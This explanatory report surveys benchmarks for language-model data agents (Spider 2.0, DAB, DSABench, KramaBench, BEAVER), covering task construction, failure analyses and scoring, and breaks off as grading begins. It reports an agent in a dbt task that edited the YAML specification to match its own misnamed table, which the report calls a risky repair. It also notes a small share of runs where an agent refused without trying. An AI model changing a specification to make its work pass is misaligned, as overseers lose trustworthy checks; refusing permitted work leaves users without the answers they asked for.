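# Testing language-model agents on data work: how the tasks are built and how they are scored

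## What does a data agent have to do that a single query does not test?

A data agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as database queries, a command line and Python, until it has finished a task on data. The task may be a question about last quarter's sales, a messy table to clean, or a whole pipeline that must produce the same tables every night. Companies already use such agents. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) cites Uber's QueryGPT, which handles more than 1.2 million interactive queries a month, and an agent inside OpenAI that thousands of employees use across 70,000 datasets. Researchers measure how well agents do this work with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a procedure for scoring each result. The older benchmarks in this field tested only whether a model could turn one question into one correct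 database query.

A relational database keeps its data in tables, with a row for each thing (a customer, an order) and a column for each property. Its schema gives the names of the tables, their columns, the type of value in each column, and how rows in one table link to rows in another. People query a database in a language called SQL. For example, `SELECT name FROM customers WHERE city = 'Oslo'` returns the names of the customers in Oslo. Nearly every database product has its own dialect of SQL. The dialects share a core but differ in their functions, especially for dates, text and geography, so a query that runs on one product can fail on another. SQLite and DuckDB are small enough to run from a file on a laptop. BigQuery and Snowflake are cloud warehouses, services that store very large tables on a provider's machines and run analytical queries on them.

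### One question in, one query out

The classic test is called text-to-SQL. The model receives a plain-language question and the database schema, and writes one SQL query. A program runs that query and a reference query, called the gold query, and compares the results. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the results match.

Two benchmarks dominated this kind of testing. Spider 1.0, from 2018, has 2,147 test questions over 40 databases, averaging 27 columns each. BIRD came later and uses larger, dirtier databases. *DataClawEval* (Meng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists BIRD as having 12,751 question-and-query pairs over 95 databases. *Spider 2.0* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that by late 2024, methods built on GPT-4 had reached 91.2% on Spider 1.0 and 73.0% on BIRD.

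Those scores are weak evidence of how well a model would do an analyst's daily work, because somebody has already done much of the job before the model sees the question. They have picked the right database, copied its schema into the prompt, and made sure that one query is enough. Ma and colleagues give an example where none of this holds. A sales analyst asks, "Which leads from last quarter should we follow up on?" The lead records are in a customer-management tool, and the call transcripts are in a separate document database. To answer, an agent has to match the leads to their transcripts, work out from the text of each call what the customer wanted, and know what makes a lead worth pursuing. No SQL query over the lead records can select on the customer's intent, because no table has a column for it.

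### The same job as a loop

Lei and colleagues put the contrast in symbols. A text-to-SQL parser is a function:

`S = f(Q, D, E | θ)`

Here Q is the question, D the schema, E any accompanying documentation, θ the parser's parameters and S the SQL query. The parser receives all its information about the problem at the start, through the terms on the right-hand side, and the function runs once.

An agent starts from the question Q, a codebase C (project files, configuration, documentation) and a database interface I, through which it can send queries. It revises the code, runs it and looks at what comes back:

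`O_k = execute(C, I, Q)`

O_k is the observation at step k. The agent keeps revising C until an observation is good enough to submit, and that last O_k is the answer A. The answer can be text, a table or an entire database.

The schema D is no longer among the agent's inputs, so the agent has to look up which tables exist through I. It also no longer has to deliver the query S. An agent may write twenty queries, most of them to explore, but the grader checks only the final result.

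This notation has no symbol for the data, although some tasks require the agent to change the data. A survey by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, adds one by writing each step of a run as a triple: an action, an observation, and the state of the data after the action. The observation shows only part of that state. For example, an agent that prints five rows of a table it has just built may miss errors in the rest.

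The loop lets an agent correct a query after seeing an error, as in a solved task from the appendix to Lei and colleagues' paper. The agent had to analyse a public database of patents, and its first SQL query applied a date function to the date columns. BigQuery returned an error because the database stores those dates as whole numbers (20180131 for 31 January 2018). The agent concluded from the error message that it had to parse the numbers into dates first, and rewrote the query. It later ran into the same kind of error again, and saved a correct result after 17 steps. A single-turn parser that makes the same mistake fails the question because it never sees the error.

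Spider 2.0-lite, a single-turn version of the benchmark with 547 questions, gives a rough measure of how much the agent loop helps. The best parser that Lei and colleagues tried on it, a prompting method called DAIL-SQL, answered 5.68% of the questions correctly with GPT-4o. GPT-4o working as an agent answered 13.16% of the same questions correctly. This is a large gap for one model, but the two set-ups also use different prompts, so the loop does not account for all of it.

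An agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies the tools, writes the prompts and runs the loop. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are commercial examples. (Zhou and colleagues use "workflow harness" differently, for the control structure that decides when an agent should plan, check or repair its work.) Lei and colleagues wrote their own harness, Spider-Agent. At each turn the model writes a short line of reasoning and then one action from a fixed list: run a shell command, create or edit a file, execute SQL, list the tables, fetch a table's column details, sample some rows, finish, or declare the task infeasible. The harness sends back the output as the next observation. It allows 30 steps and stops the run early if the model produces the same result three times in a row or an action takes more than 120 seconds.

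A data agent's benchmark score depends a good deal on its harness as well as its model. With GPT-4o as the model, three existing agent frameworks (AutoEval, Reflexion and CodeR) solved between 5.70% and 7.91% of Spider 2.0, while Spider-Agent solved 12.34%.

### A dbt task from start to finish

The tasks least like a single query use dbt, a popular tool for building tables inside a warehouse. A dbt project is a repository, a folder of files under version control, in which each SQL file holds the query that produces one table. Practitioners call such a table a data model, which is unrelated to machine-learning models. A file can refer to tables that other files produce, so the project forms a dependency graph from the raw source tables to the finished ones. The command `dbt run` works out the order and builds all the tables. The project also contains YAML files, which list each table's columns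 with short descriptions, and Markdown files with longer explanations.

To make a test item, Lei and colleagues took a working project and ran it from end to end to make sure it had no bugs. They then deleted the SQL files that build one to three of the finished tables, along with the files upstream of them, but left the YAML descriptions in place. The agent therefore finds a project that describes certain tables but has no code to build them. In a conference talk also titled *Spider 2.0*, Lei and Chen (2025) call this job "DAG completion", where DAG stands for directed acyclic graph, the technical name for such a web of dependencies.

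One of these items comes from a package for data from Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers. The short instruction is to produce a daily overview of sales work, including finished tasks, events, new leads and the status of open deals. The YAML file, not the instruction, lists the report's columns.

The model o1-preview solved the item in 20 steps. It first listed the project's folders, then read the YAML file and two existing SQL files to see how the project's queries were written. Next it listed the tables in the database. It wrote no SQL of its own until the eleventh step, when it created a file that starts from a list of calendar days so that the report can have a row for each day. It then ran dbt, which produced a warning that it could not find `salesforce_daily_activity`, a table described in the YAML file. The agent had named its own table `salesforce_daily_sales_activity`.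 It reasoned that it should remove the old entry from the YAML file and add a description of its new table. It then looked at five rows of the output, ran dbt once more and submitted the database file.

Lei and colleagues list this run as a success, but the repair looks risky. The YAML file is part of the specification, and the agent planned to change the specification to fit its own work. A human reviewer might well have sent the repair back.

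(They also report that solved tasks took 9 steps on average and 17 at most, which does not fit with a solved example of 20.)

In a second dbt task, the agent had to complete a project that tracks monthly recurring revenue, the amount subscribers pay each month. One column had to classify how each customer's payments changed from the previous month. The agent listed all the files, read the YAML and SQL files for two tables, edited both SQL files, ran dbt, and looked at five rows. It never opened `mrr.md`, the file that defines the permitted categories, so it made up its own categories.

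Most of the file names in this run match those in a public sample project, dbt Labs' *Monthly Recurring Revenue (MRR) playbook*, and the task probably derives from it. If so, the sample project shows what the agent missed. Its YAML file has an entry for the category column, but the entry only points to a passage in `mrr.md`, so an agent that reads only the YAML file does not see the definition. The following table compares the sample project's categories with those in the agent's query.

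| Customer's situation | Category in dbt Labs' project | Category in the agent's query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First month as a subscriber | new | New Business |
| Back after a gap | reactivation | New Business |
| Pays more than last month | upgrade | Expansion |
| Pays less than last month | downgrade | Contraction |
| Has stopped paying | churn | Churn |
| Pays the same | (empty) | Renewal |
| Paid in neither month | (empty) | Resurrection |

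Some of the errors are only in the names. The agent calls an upgrade "Expansion", a reasonable word that a colleague would understand, but a report that filters on "upgrade" would return no rows. Other errors are in the logic. The agent's query does not distinguish returning customers from new ones, and it labels people "Resurrection" when they did not pay last month and are not paying now.

None of this produces an error message. The SQL is valid, and five rows of the result would look fine to anyone who had not read the definitions. Zhou and colleagues call this a silent failure, in which the agent finishes without any explicit error but the output is wrong in meaning. Feedback from execution helped correct the patent query, but it does not help here, and the agent could avoid the mistake only by reading one more file.

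### Building Spider 2.0

Spider 2.0 was the first benchmark to include both tasks of this kind and text-to-SQL questions on a large scale, and most later papers contrast their own tests with it. It has 632 tasks over 213 databases. Eight computer science students and researchers, all proficient in SQL, wrote and checked the tasks.

They first chose the databases, accepting only those with more than 200 columns or with a nested schema, in which a single column holds a list or a record with its own fields. Google Analytics, for example, stores all the parameters of a website event in one column, which a query has to unpack first. The collection includes 74 databases on BigQuery, 54 on Snowflake, 40 on DuckDB, 30 on SQLite, 10 on PostgreSQL and 5 on ClickHouse. They then gathered 1,021 complicated SQL queries and 157 dbt and Fivetran projects from the tutorials and forums for these databases,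 and kept 547 of the queries and 78 of the projects.

The difference in scale from the older tests is considerable:

| | Spider 1.0 | BIRD | Spider 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Columns per database | 27.1 | 54.2 | 743.5 |
| Words and symbols per gold query | 18.5 | 30.9 | 148.3 |
| Rows per database | about 2,000 | about 549,000 | about 5.3 billion |

When a schema has 744 columns, even including it in a prompt is a problem, and finding the right columns is a separate task.

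A language model may have seen queries from public tutorials during training and could reproduce them from memory, a problem known as leakage, so the annotators rewrote the queries. They made surface changes to 84.2% of the examples, by altering the parameters, changing the answer format or adding a calculation, and changed the meaning of the question in 42%, with some examples receiving both kinds of change. For example, one original query found the 50 weather stations closest to downtown Chicago, and another counted bicycle trips in New York on rainy and dry days. The annotators merged them into a question about the average number of trips in New York on rainy and dry days in 2016, using the weather station nearest to the city's centre. A model that has memorised both tutorials still has to work out how to combine them. It is hard to say whether this removes leakage completely, since the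 underlying databases and most of the building blocks are still public.

Some questions come with a document that the solver has to apply. One asks how often visitors to a web shop go from a product list page to a product detail page. The database doesn't label pages by type, so the solver has to identify them using a rule in the document. The rule depends on the number of segments in the web address, certain category names, and whether the last segment contains a plus sign.

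The annotators wrote each instruction in two versions because they found that a question phrased naturally is often ambiguous. The agent's version of one task asks for the details of the five longest bike-share trips that began in the second half of 2017. The version for parsers also lists every detail required, from the trip ID to the rider's age and the name of the region. The agent can find this missing information in a file in the project folder that shows the format of the answer. People comparing scores from the two settings can easily overlook that the agent has a vaguer question as well as more freedom.

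The agent must produce a string or a number in 162 of the 632 tasks (25.6%), a table in 392 (62.0%), and a changed database in the remaining 78 (12.3%), which are all dbt projects. A script written for each task checks whether the output passes, and the success rate is the share of tasks that pass.

At least three annotators reviewed each item. The first round of review found errors in 45% of the examples and the second in 5%, which the team then corrected. But Ma and colleagues cite a later audit that put the error rate of the Snowflake version at 62.8%.

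### The first scores, and the end of the original setting

The 2024 results are out of date, but they explain why the benchmark drew so much attention. The best agent, Spider-Agent with o1-preview, solved 21.36% of the full set. Spider-Agent solved 14.87% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 12.34% with GPT-4o. On the dbt projects alone, the best agent solved 10 of 78. Single-turn parsers did far worse. DAIL-SQL with GPT-4o scored 86.6% on Spider 1.0 and 57.4% on BIRD, but only 5.68% on Spider 2.0-lite and 2.20% on Spider 2.0-snow.

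SQL dialect accounts for part of the difficulty. Lei and colleagues tested the same 180 questions on BigQuery and Snowflake. The success rate was 12.78% on BigQuery and 6.6% on Snowflake.

The project's website, XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0*, lists lower figures than these, 17.1% for o1-preview and 10.1% for GPT-4o, which come from an earlier version of the benchmark.

The full 632-task setting no longer exists. On 22 May 2025 XLANG Lab removed it and introduced a set of 68 dbt tasks, all on DuckDB. The original had 68 DuckDB tasks too, so the new set is most likely the old dbt collection without the ten projects on PostgreSQL. Three variants remain:

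- Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions, all on Snowflake.
- Spider 2.0-Lite also has 547, divided among BigQuery (214), Snowflake (198) and SQLite (135).
- Spider 2.0-DBT has the 68 repository tasks.

The website still labels Snow and Lite as text-to-SQL, but since December 2024 the lab has recommended running an agent on them and submitting result tables instead of SQL. "Spider 2.0-Snow" can therefore mean either a single-turn test or an agent test on the same questions, so the 90.31% at the top of its leaderboard is not comparable to DAIL-SQL's 2.20%. The number of repository tasks, the part of Spider 2.0 least like a single query, has fallen to 68.

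### What later tests add

Spider 2.0 still provides the data in a database and identifies that database for the agent. Later benchmarks remove these advantages in different ways.

*DSABench* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026) has 815 tasks in which the agent must find the databases it needs in a catalogue of 11 to 166 candidates. Of these tasks, 618 need more than one database. One question is about the vocal types in a song that shares its title with a film, which the user describes only by its rental fee and the number of copies in stock. The agent must get the title, *Badlands*, from the film database and use it to query the music database, so selecting the right two databases is not enough.

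The Data Agent Benchmark (DAB), by Ma and colleagues, focuses on messy data. After interviewing six companies that were building data agents, they took public datasets, split each one's tables across at least two database systems, and damaged the data in realistic ways. For example, a book is `bid_123` in one table and `bref_123` in another, and a contract's value may appear as 1500000, 1.5M or "one million five hundred thousand dollars" in different rows. The current version has 104 questions over 17 datasets. *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (2026) tested its system on an earlier version with 54 questions over 12 datasets, so two DAB scores may come from different versions.

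*ELT-Bench* (Jin, Zhu and Kang, 2025) sets 100 extract, load, transform (ELT) tasks, in which the agent has to gather the data before querying it. The source data is scattered over web interfaces, cloud storage, databases and plain files. According to *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), the agent first writes configuration files for Airbyte, a tool that copies data from one system to another, and starts the jobs that load everything into Snowflake. Once those jobs finish, it sets up a dbt project and writes the SQL for the target tables. The best agent of early 2025 averaged 89 steps per pipeline, against 9 for a solved task in Spider 2.0.

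DataClawEval and DAComp come closest to a data engineer's ordinary work. For each of DataClawEval's 100 tasks, Meng and colleagues took production code from a company and reconstructed the request behind it. The tasks use five engines, one of which, FlinkSQL, processes data as a continuous stream, so the agent also has to decide how long to wait for late records. *DAComp* (Lei, Meng and colleagues, 2025) has 30 tasks in which the agent builds a repository from nothing, with more than 2,000 lines of code on average, and 50 in which it changes an existing repository to meet a new requirement. In another 30, the agent plans the engineering work. The remaining 100 are business questions with no single right answer, which the agent answers in a written report with charts.

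In DABstep, the agent writes code over financial records to answer factual questions that take several steps. KramaBench consists of data-science pipelines over files such as CSVs. Neither uses a database. BIRD-INTERACT, a successor to BIRD, gives the agent an incomplete request and lets it ask a simulated user questions before committing to its SQL.

| Test | Environment | Required output | Type of grading |
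| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spider 2.0 (original, 632 tasks, withdrawn) | Project files and live databases on six systems | Text, table or changed database | Script for each task, pass or fail |
| Spider 2.0-Snow (547) | Snowflake | SQL or a result table | Comparison with the gold result |
| Spider 2.0-Lite (547) | BigQuery, Snowflake, SQLite | SQL or a result table | Comparison with the gold result |
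| Spider 2.0-DBT (68) | dbt repository on DuckDB | Changed database | Comparison with the gold tables |
| ELT-Bench (100) | Five kinds of data source, Airbyte, Snowflake, dbt | Loaded source tables and finished data models | Separate success rates for loading and transformation |
| DAComp, engineering (110) | Repositories for business software data | Repository, or a written plan | Execution with partial credit; language-model judge for plans |
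| DAComp, analysis (100) | Tables ready for analysis | Report with charts | Language-model judge with rubrics |
| DAB (104) | Four database systems, Python | Free-form answer | Python script for each question |
| DABstep (450) | Financial records, code execution | Short answer | Match with the reference answer |
| KramaBench (104) | Flat files, code execution | Scripts for a pipeline | Language-model judge, in DAComp's classification |
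| DSABench (815) | Searchable catalogue of databases | Choice of databases, plan and SQL | Exact set of databases, structure of the plan, execution |
| BIRD-INTERACT | Database, documentation and a simulated user | SQL | Test cases run on the database |
| DataClawEval (100) | Isolated container with one of five engines | Code and output tables | Rule-based script for the output and the working process |

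## Is finding the right tables and documents the hard part?

Most failures remain even when researchers give agents the tables, columns and documents they need. When a database is small, the whole schema fits in the prompt and the model doesn't need to search. In a company's warehouse, an agent first has to find the right items among hundreds or thousands, and in 2024 this looked like one of the main obstacles. The search still hurts agents' performance a lot when the catalogue is large and the names are obscure.

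### Why a full listing is not enough

Language models read text in tokens, pieces of about four characters in English. One line of a schema listing, with a column's name, type and a short description, takes roughly 30 to 40 tokens. Listing a database with 800 columns, about the average in Spider 2.0, therefore takes about 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. For comparison, *AutoLink* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that two methods that put the whole schema in the prompt five times per question used about 170,000 tokens per question on Spider 2.0-Lite, or about 34,000 each time, including the model's output.

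Current models accept prompts several times that long, so the average database now fits, but the largest ones still do not. *ReFoRCE* (Deng, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google Analytics database with a separate table for each day from 1 August 2016 to 1 August 2017. Each table's definition takes up more than 150 kilobytes, and together the definitions take up more than 50 megabytes, or over 12 million tokens. Most of this is repetition. A query can cover many such tables at once with a wildcard and a filter on the date in the table's name, but Lei and colleagues found that 2024 models made little use of this feature, even after seeing examples.

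According to Deng and colleagues, whose experience is with models from 2024, a model may also lose track of details in the task description once the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

Even a complete listing can lack information needed to write the query. For a nested column, it may give a type and a one-line description, but not what each field inside it holds. Sample rows would help, but even a few rows of a nested column can be too long for the prompt. Many BigQuery databases also declare no foreign keys, which specify how columns match across tables, so the model has to guess the matches from names and descriptions.

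*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024), a test built from private data warehouses, includes an example where the names are little help. A user asks about the rooms in the "Stata building" and the teaching of the departments that use them. To connect rooms to courses, the query has to match a column called `FCLT_ROOM_KEY` with one called `MEET_PLACE`. The table of rooms identifies buildings only by a key. A different table, `BUILDINGS`, lists the Ray and Maria Stata Center under the key 32. The finished query contains 32 but does not mention `BUILDINGS`, so an agent that looks only for the tables its query will use cannot get the number.

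Some definitions appear only in documents, not in the database, such as the rule for recognising a product list page in Spider 2.0's web-shop question.

### Two ways to explore a schema

Agents therefore look up the schema piece by piece. They list table names, fetch the details of a few tables, sample some rows, search column descriptions by meaning, and drop whatever seems irrelevant. Researchers use the term "schema linking" for working out which tables and columns a question refers to.

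In AutoLink, the model never sees the full schema. A program first turns every column's name, table, type and description into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then handles each question as follows:

1. The program retrieves the 100 columns closest in meaning to the question and gives them to the model, along with the names of all the tables.
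2. The model works in turns, at most ten. It can run small SQL queries to look at column names or sample values, with the output cut off after five rows.
3. If it suspects that a column is missing, it can describe that column in its own words and search again. Each such search returns three new columns.
4. It can also draft a complete answer query and run it, to see whether the database complains about something missing.
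5. It adds useful columns to its selection and stops when it judges the selection complete. A separate step then writes the SQL.

On Spider 2.0-Lite, the selection contained every column in the gold query for 91.2% of questions, against 64.0% for the next best method. On databases with more than 3,000 columns, the competing methods fell below 40% while AutoLink stayed near 90%. The repeated searching in step 3 contributed most, and without it the figure drops to 84.5%. (The percentages fit a sample of 250 questions and not the full 547, presumably because only some gold queries are public.)

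Yet only 34.92% of the final queries were correct. If the sample is representative, AutoLink had all the columns it needed and still got the answer wrong on more than half of the questions. Some of those may be faults in the gold answers, but other results in the same paper also suggest that finding columns is not enough:

| Method | Columns kept, on average | Questions with every needed column | Execution accuracy with DeepSeek-R1 |
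| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LinkAlign | 21 | 36.4% | 33.09% |
| RSL-SQL | 26 | 52.0% | 30.53% |
| AutoLink | 159 | 91.2% | 34.92% |

AutoLink finds every needed column for a share of questions 55 percentage points higher than LinkAlign's, but its accuracy is less than two points higher. The comparison is confounded because each method also writes SQL in its own way. When Wang and colleagues used the same SQL-writing step for all the methods they compared, those that found more of the needed columns produced more correct queries. The column measure is also strict, since it requires every column in one particular gold query, and a different correct query might use others.

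ReFoRCE focuses more on learning what the columns contain. It first merges tables whose names share a prefix or suffix, keeping one full definition and only the names of the rest. For the Google Analytics database, this would cut the listing from 12 million tokens to roughly 40,000. The model then writes down the expected answer format, such as the columns and the number of rows, and later prompts repeat it so that the model keeps following it.

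Next, a second chat session writes ten or more small queries that list the distinct values in columns that might be useful. It starts with plain columns and moves on to nested ones, with at most 100 rows per query. When a query fails, the model corrects it and any remaining queries likely to have the same fault. The model then writes an answer query, which it runs and revises until it gets the same result twice. The whole procedure runs three times in parallel, and the three results go to a vote.

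One of its rules rejects any result that is empty or has a column containing only zeros. This catches many broken queries, but it would also reject a correct answer of zero.

With o1-preview, ReFoRCE answered 31.26% of the Spider 2.0-Snow questions correctly, compared with 23.58% for Spider-Agent using the same model. A later survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), gives ReFoRCE's score as about 35.8% and reports that most of its gain comes from the compression stage, which makes the schema short enough to read. The exploration and voting stages that follow apparently contribute less, even together.

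### Spider 2.0's failures in 2024

Lei and colleagues compared success rates on different kinds of Spider 2.0 tasks, leaving out the dbt projects:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Database with nested columns | 117 | 10.34% |
| No nested columns | 430 | 27.38% |
| Needs an external document | 82 | 11.54% |
| No external document | 465 | 26.64% |

The second gap comes mostly from trouble applying information the agent already has, although both gaps look like trouble finding it. When Lei and colleagues read the failed runs, they found that the agent had the document and had usually explored the database well and chosen a sensible strategy, but failed to turn the document's rule into SQL.

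They also sorted the errors in 300 randomly chosen examples. Schema linking accounted for 27.6%, with wrong columns more common than wrong tables. A larger group, 35.5%, consisted of faulty analysis:

- In 17.7% of cases, the model planned the sequence of nested queries badly.
- In 10.3%, it misused a function of the SQL dialect, typically one for dates or geography.
- In 7.5%, it got a more advanced calculation wrong. For instance, one query divided trips into groups by the number of trips when the question asked for groups by duration.

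Another 8.3% were errors in joining tables. If these count as failures to understand the schema, the two groups are almost equal. So even in 2024, finding the right columns was at most half of the problem.

Lei and colleagues also tested models without requiring them to search for function documentation. For each question in Spider 2.0-lite, they put the documentation of the SQL functions it might need in the prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 5.68% to 5.85%, which is one more question out of 547. The accuracy of o1-preview fell from 12.60% to 9.51%, or about 17 questions. Only GPT-4o improved, though they describe the result as a slight improvement. The models mostly knew the functions already, but had trouble using them to compute what the user had asked for.

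### The Data Agent Benchmark

DAB, by Ma and colleagues, has results for much stronger models. The six companies they interviewed work in technology, finance, food services, e-commerce, software services and healthcare, and four difficulties kept coming up:

- The data for one question sits in several database systems with different query languages.
- Different databases write the identifier of the same thing differently.
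- The value that answers the question is buried in free text.
- The question takes expertise that nobody can infer from the data. For example, an analyst has to know to compute a share's volatility from adjusted closing prices, which allow for splits and dividends.

Each of the 104 questions involves the first difficulty and at least one of the next two. Of these questions, 73% require the agent to reconcile identifiers, 84% to extract values from text, and 62% to apply domain knowledge.

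The companies' own data is confidential, and building each public substitute took about 50 hours. In a dataset on US government spending, Ma and colleagues altered identifiers by swapping characters that look alike, such as 0 and O or 1 and I, with a probability of about 0.1 per character, separately in each table. An award number with ten such characters has a 35% chance of staying unchanged in one table and a 12% chance in both. An ordinary join, which needs exact matches, would therefore lose most of the rows.

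To hide values in text, they had GPT-4o rewrite a free-text column to mention each value in passing, then deleted the column that originally held the values. In a dataset of books, for example, the publisher, language and publication date now appear only in sentences in a column called `details`.

Three agents attempted each question five times. In the main experiment, they received a description of the databases with their schemas and a file of hints about the damage. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness did best, solving 57% of the questions on an average attempt (pass@1) and 70% in at least one of five attempts (pass@5). Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 52% per attempt and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 48%. These averages give each dataset equal weight, but scores varied widely between datasets. GPT-5.5 got every attempt right on a set of local business reviews and 18% of attempts right on a set of security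 vulnerabilities with 95 megabytes of text. No agent solved any of the three questions about patents.

Ma and colleagues then took away the hints, and after that the schemas as well:

| What the agent receives | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemas and hints | 57% | 52% | 48% |
| Schemas only | 58% | 48% | 50% |
| Neither | 55% | 47% | 43% |

No score differs from the first row by more than 5 points. The second and third rows show the effect of the schemas alone, a difference of 3 points for GPT-5.5, 1 for Gemini and 7 for Claude. Without schemas, the agents made three to nine more tool calls per attempt, and this extra exploring recovered most of the missing information.

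Hints sometimes made results worse. On one question about customer records, an agent found the right answer, then read a hint about damaged identifiers that applied only to other questions, and changed its answer to a wrong one. On the government spending data, the hints helped because agents never noticed the altered award numbers without them.

### Why DAB's agents failed

To find out what went wrong, two of the researchers read 30 failed runs and defined a set of failure types. GPT-5 then applied these to 196 failed runs, one for each agent and question. Among the runs that finished with a wrong answer, the breakdown was:

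| Failure | Share | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong implementation | 57% | A search pattern for a publication year picks up part of the book's ISBN |
| Wrong plan | 31% | The agent averages the books' average ratings when it should average the individual reviews |
| Wrong data | 11% | The agent looks for a book's language in `description` when it is in `details` |
| No real attempt | 1% | The agent refuses without using any tool |

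Many of the implementation errors involve regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The agents used them for nearly all extraction from text, though a language model could have read the passage instead. In the patents data, dates appear in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019", and no pattern the agents wrote covered all of them. In a cancer dataset, a pattern for "MALE" also matched "FEMALE".

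The labels are rough. One researcher checked 30 of the runs and agreed exactly with GPT-5 on 20 of them (67%), partly on 3, and not at all on 7. When GPT-5.4 labelled the same runs, it put implementation at 44% and planning at 42%, which nearly closed the gap between them. The share for wrong data hardly changed, at 13%. We can be fairly confident that DAB's agents seldom failed because they looked in the wrong place, but much less confident about whether planning or coding was the bigger weakness.

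This doesn't show that search has become easy, because most DAB datasets have few tables to search. Of the 17 datasets, 15 have six tables or fewer, while Chen and colleagues count about 53 tables per database in Spider 2.0 and 102 in BEAVER. The failure types come from a dataset of books and reviews with two tables. One dataset, on the stock market, has 2,754 tables, and all three agents solved at least 80% of its questions. But it probably has one table per share or fund, in which case an agent can find the right table by name.

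### Tests with more to search

DSABench, by Luo and colleagues, has a catalogue of 66 candidate databases on average, and a task can need up to eight of them. The agent can search summaries, schemas and relationships. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, choosing exactly the right set for 60.55% of tasks with a routine that let it search repeatedly. Seven models averaged 53.5% with this routine, compared with 21.9% when they received fixed evidence and had to choose at once.

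Finding every database a task needs is hard because the chance of missing at least one grows with the number needed. On tasks that combine independent results from several databases, the top ten search results contained 84% of the needed databases. If a task needs three and the misses are independent, the chance of finding all three is 0.84³, or 59%, close to the measured 61%.

Luo and colleagues also counted how many of the 815 tasks remained after each stage in one fixed set-up. The counts can include half tasks because each of the two readings of an ambiguous request counts as half a task.

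| Stage passed | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly the right databases | 482.5 | 489.5 |
| Also the right structure (the type of task, and which query feeds which) | 282 | 269.5 |
| Also every query correct | 94 | 87 |

More tasks fail at choosing the databases than at any other stage (332.5 for Claude), but the last stage has the lowest pass rate. Only a third of the tasks that reached it with the right databases and structure passed. The best configuration of any model completed 16.99% of the whole benchmark, and it was allowed to ask the user one question.

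On the 105 ambiguous tasks, being allowed to ask one question raised the share with the right databases from 18–20% to 58–61%. The agents had often chosen the wrong database on these tasks because the request did not make clear which one the user meant, and more searching would not have fixed that. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that some requests leave out conditions that are in the gold queries, so part of the loss at the last stage may not be the agents' fault.

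*KramaBench* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the files they need. It has 104 tasks in six fields and 1,764 files, and each task comes with all the files from its field. The amount of searching varies widely. The 12 astronomy tasks share 1,556 files, while 21 tasks in archaeology and biomedicine have only five or seven. In this first version, OpenAI's o3 scored 9.6% when it saw only file names and 20.8% when it also saw the first rows of each file, so file names alone were a poor guide.

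The later conference version, *KRAMABENCH* (Lai, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), includes the most direct test of this question. The best system scored 55% when it had to find the files itself. When systems were given the right files, the top score was 62%. Search therefore accounts for about 7 of the 45 points that the best system lost.

Agents still spend much of their effort finding the right tables and documents. *Unsupervised Tool Evolution for Coding Agents in Data-Lake Analytics* (2026) describes coding agents that build their own library of tools. Three of the five tools they used most on KramaBench locate data: one finds the files that cover a concept, one searches all files for a column name or value, and one lists the available data. The other two load badly formatted files.

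BEAVER is the hardest of these tests. Its 9,128 questions come from the query logs of three private data warehouses, or from recombined parts of logged queries that experts checked. No public model has seen the data in training, and the gold queries are about twice as long as those in Spider 2.0. The best agents with GPT-5.2 reached 10.8% accuracy. This rose to 30.1% when Chen and colleagues supplied the right tables, join keys and columns, a breakdown of the question into smaller ones, and facts such as the number of the Stata building.

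Those aids include some of the planning, so the increase is not due to search alone. In *Enterprise Text-to-SQL*, Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues (2026) gave a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, only the tables, columns and join keys for 621 of the questions. With a simple prompt, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 11.4%. The share of queries with a wrong column fell from 34.9% to 11.3%, but the share that ran and gave a wrong result rose from 38.8% to 53.1%. Many of the questions that no longer failed at the search step failed later, in the analysis.

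The next table sets these experiments side by side.

| Test | What the researchers supplied | Agent searches | Search done for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAB, GPT-5.5 | Schemas | 55% | 58% |
| KramaBench, best scores | The right files | 55% | 62% |
| BEAVER, GPT-5.2 | Tables, columns, join keys, domain facts, smaller questions | 10.8% | 30.1% |
| BEAVER, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Tables, columns, join keys | 5.0% | 11.4% |

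Search is still a bottleneck, though DAB requires little of it. BEAVER's warehouses have cryptic names and undeclared links, and giving the weaker model the right tables and columns more than doubled its score there. But in every row, most of the failures remain even when search is no longer a problem. An agent that always found the right data would still get more than a third of the answers wrong on DAB and KramaBench and more than two-thirds on BEAVER, because it would still plan the wrong calculation or carry it out incorrectly.

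These tests may also understate how hard the search is in a real company. The largest catalogue in DSABench has 166 databases, whereas OpenAI's data platform has 70,000 datasets. None of the tests above has a catalogue of that size, though *LakeQA* (2026), whose questions combine Wikipedia pages with US government datasets, uses a collection on the scale of a million items. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes finding the right table as one of the most time-consuming parts of an analysis at the company. Many of the tables look alike, and their schemas and past queries are not enough to show what they contain. The company's agent gets around this by reading the code that generates each table, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI develops six layer context system to help employees navigate 600 petabytes*.

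## How does a grader decide whether an answer is right?

After an agent finishes its calculation, a grading program judges the result. If the result is a number, a list or a table, the program usually compares it with a reference answer that a person prepared in advance. This comparison can produce a false positive, where the program marks a wrong result right, or a false negative, where it marks a correct result wrong.

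### Why graders compare results

The simplest method, exact match accuracy, compares the text of the predicted query with that of the gold query and gives 1 point if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. But many different SQL queries can return the same rows. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* notes that a query that lists its conditions in a different order scores 0 even though it returns the same result.

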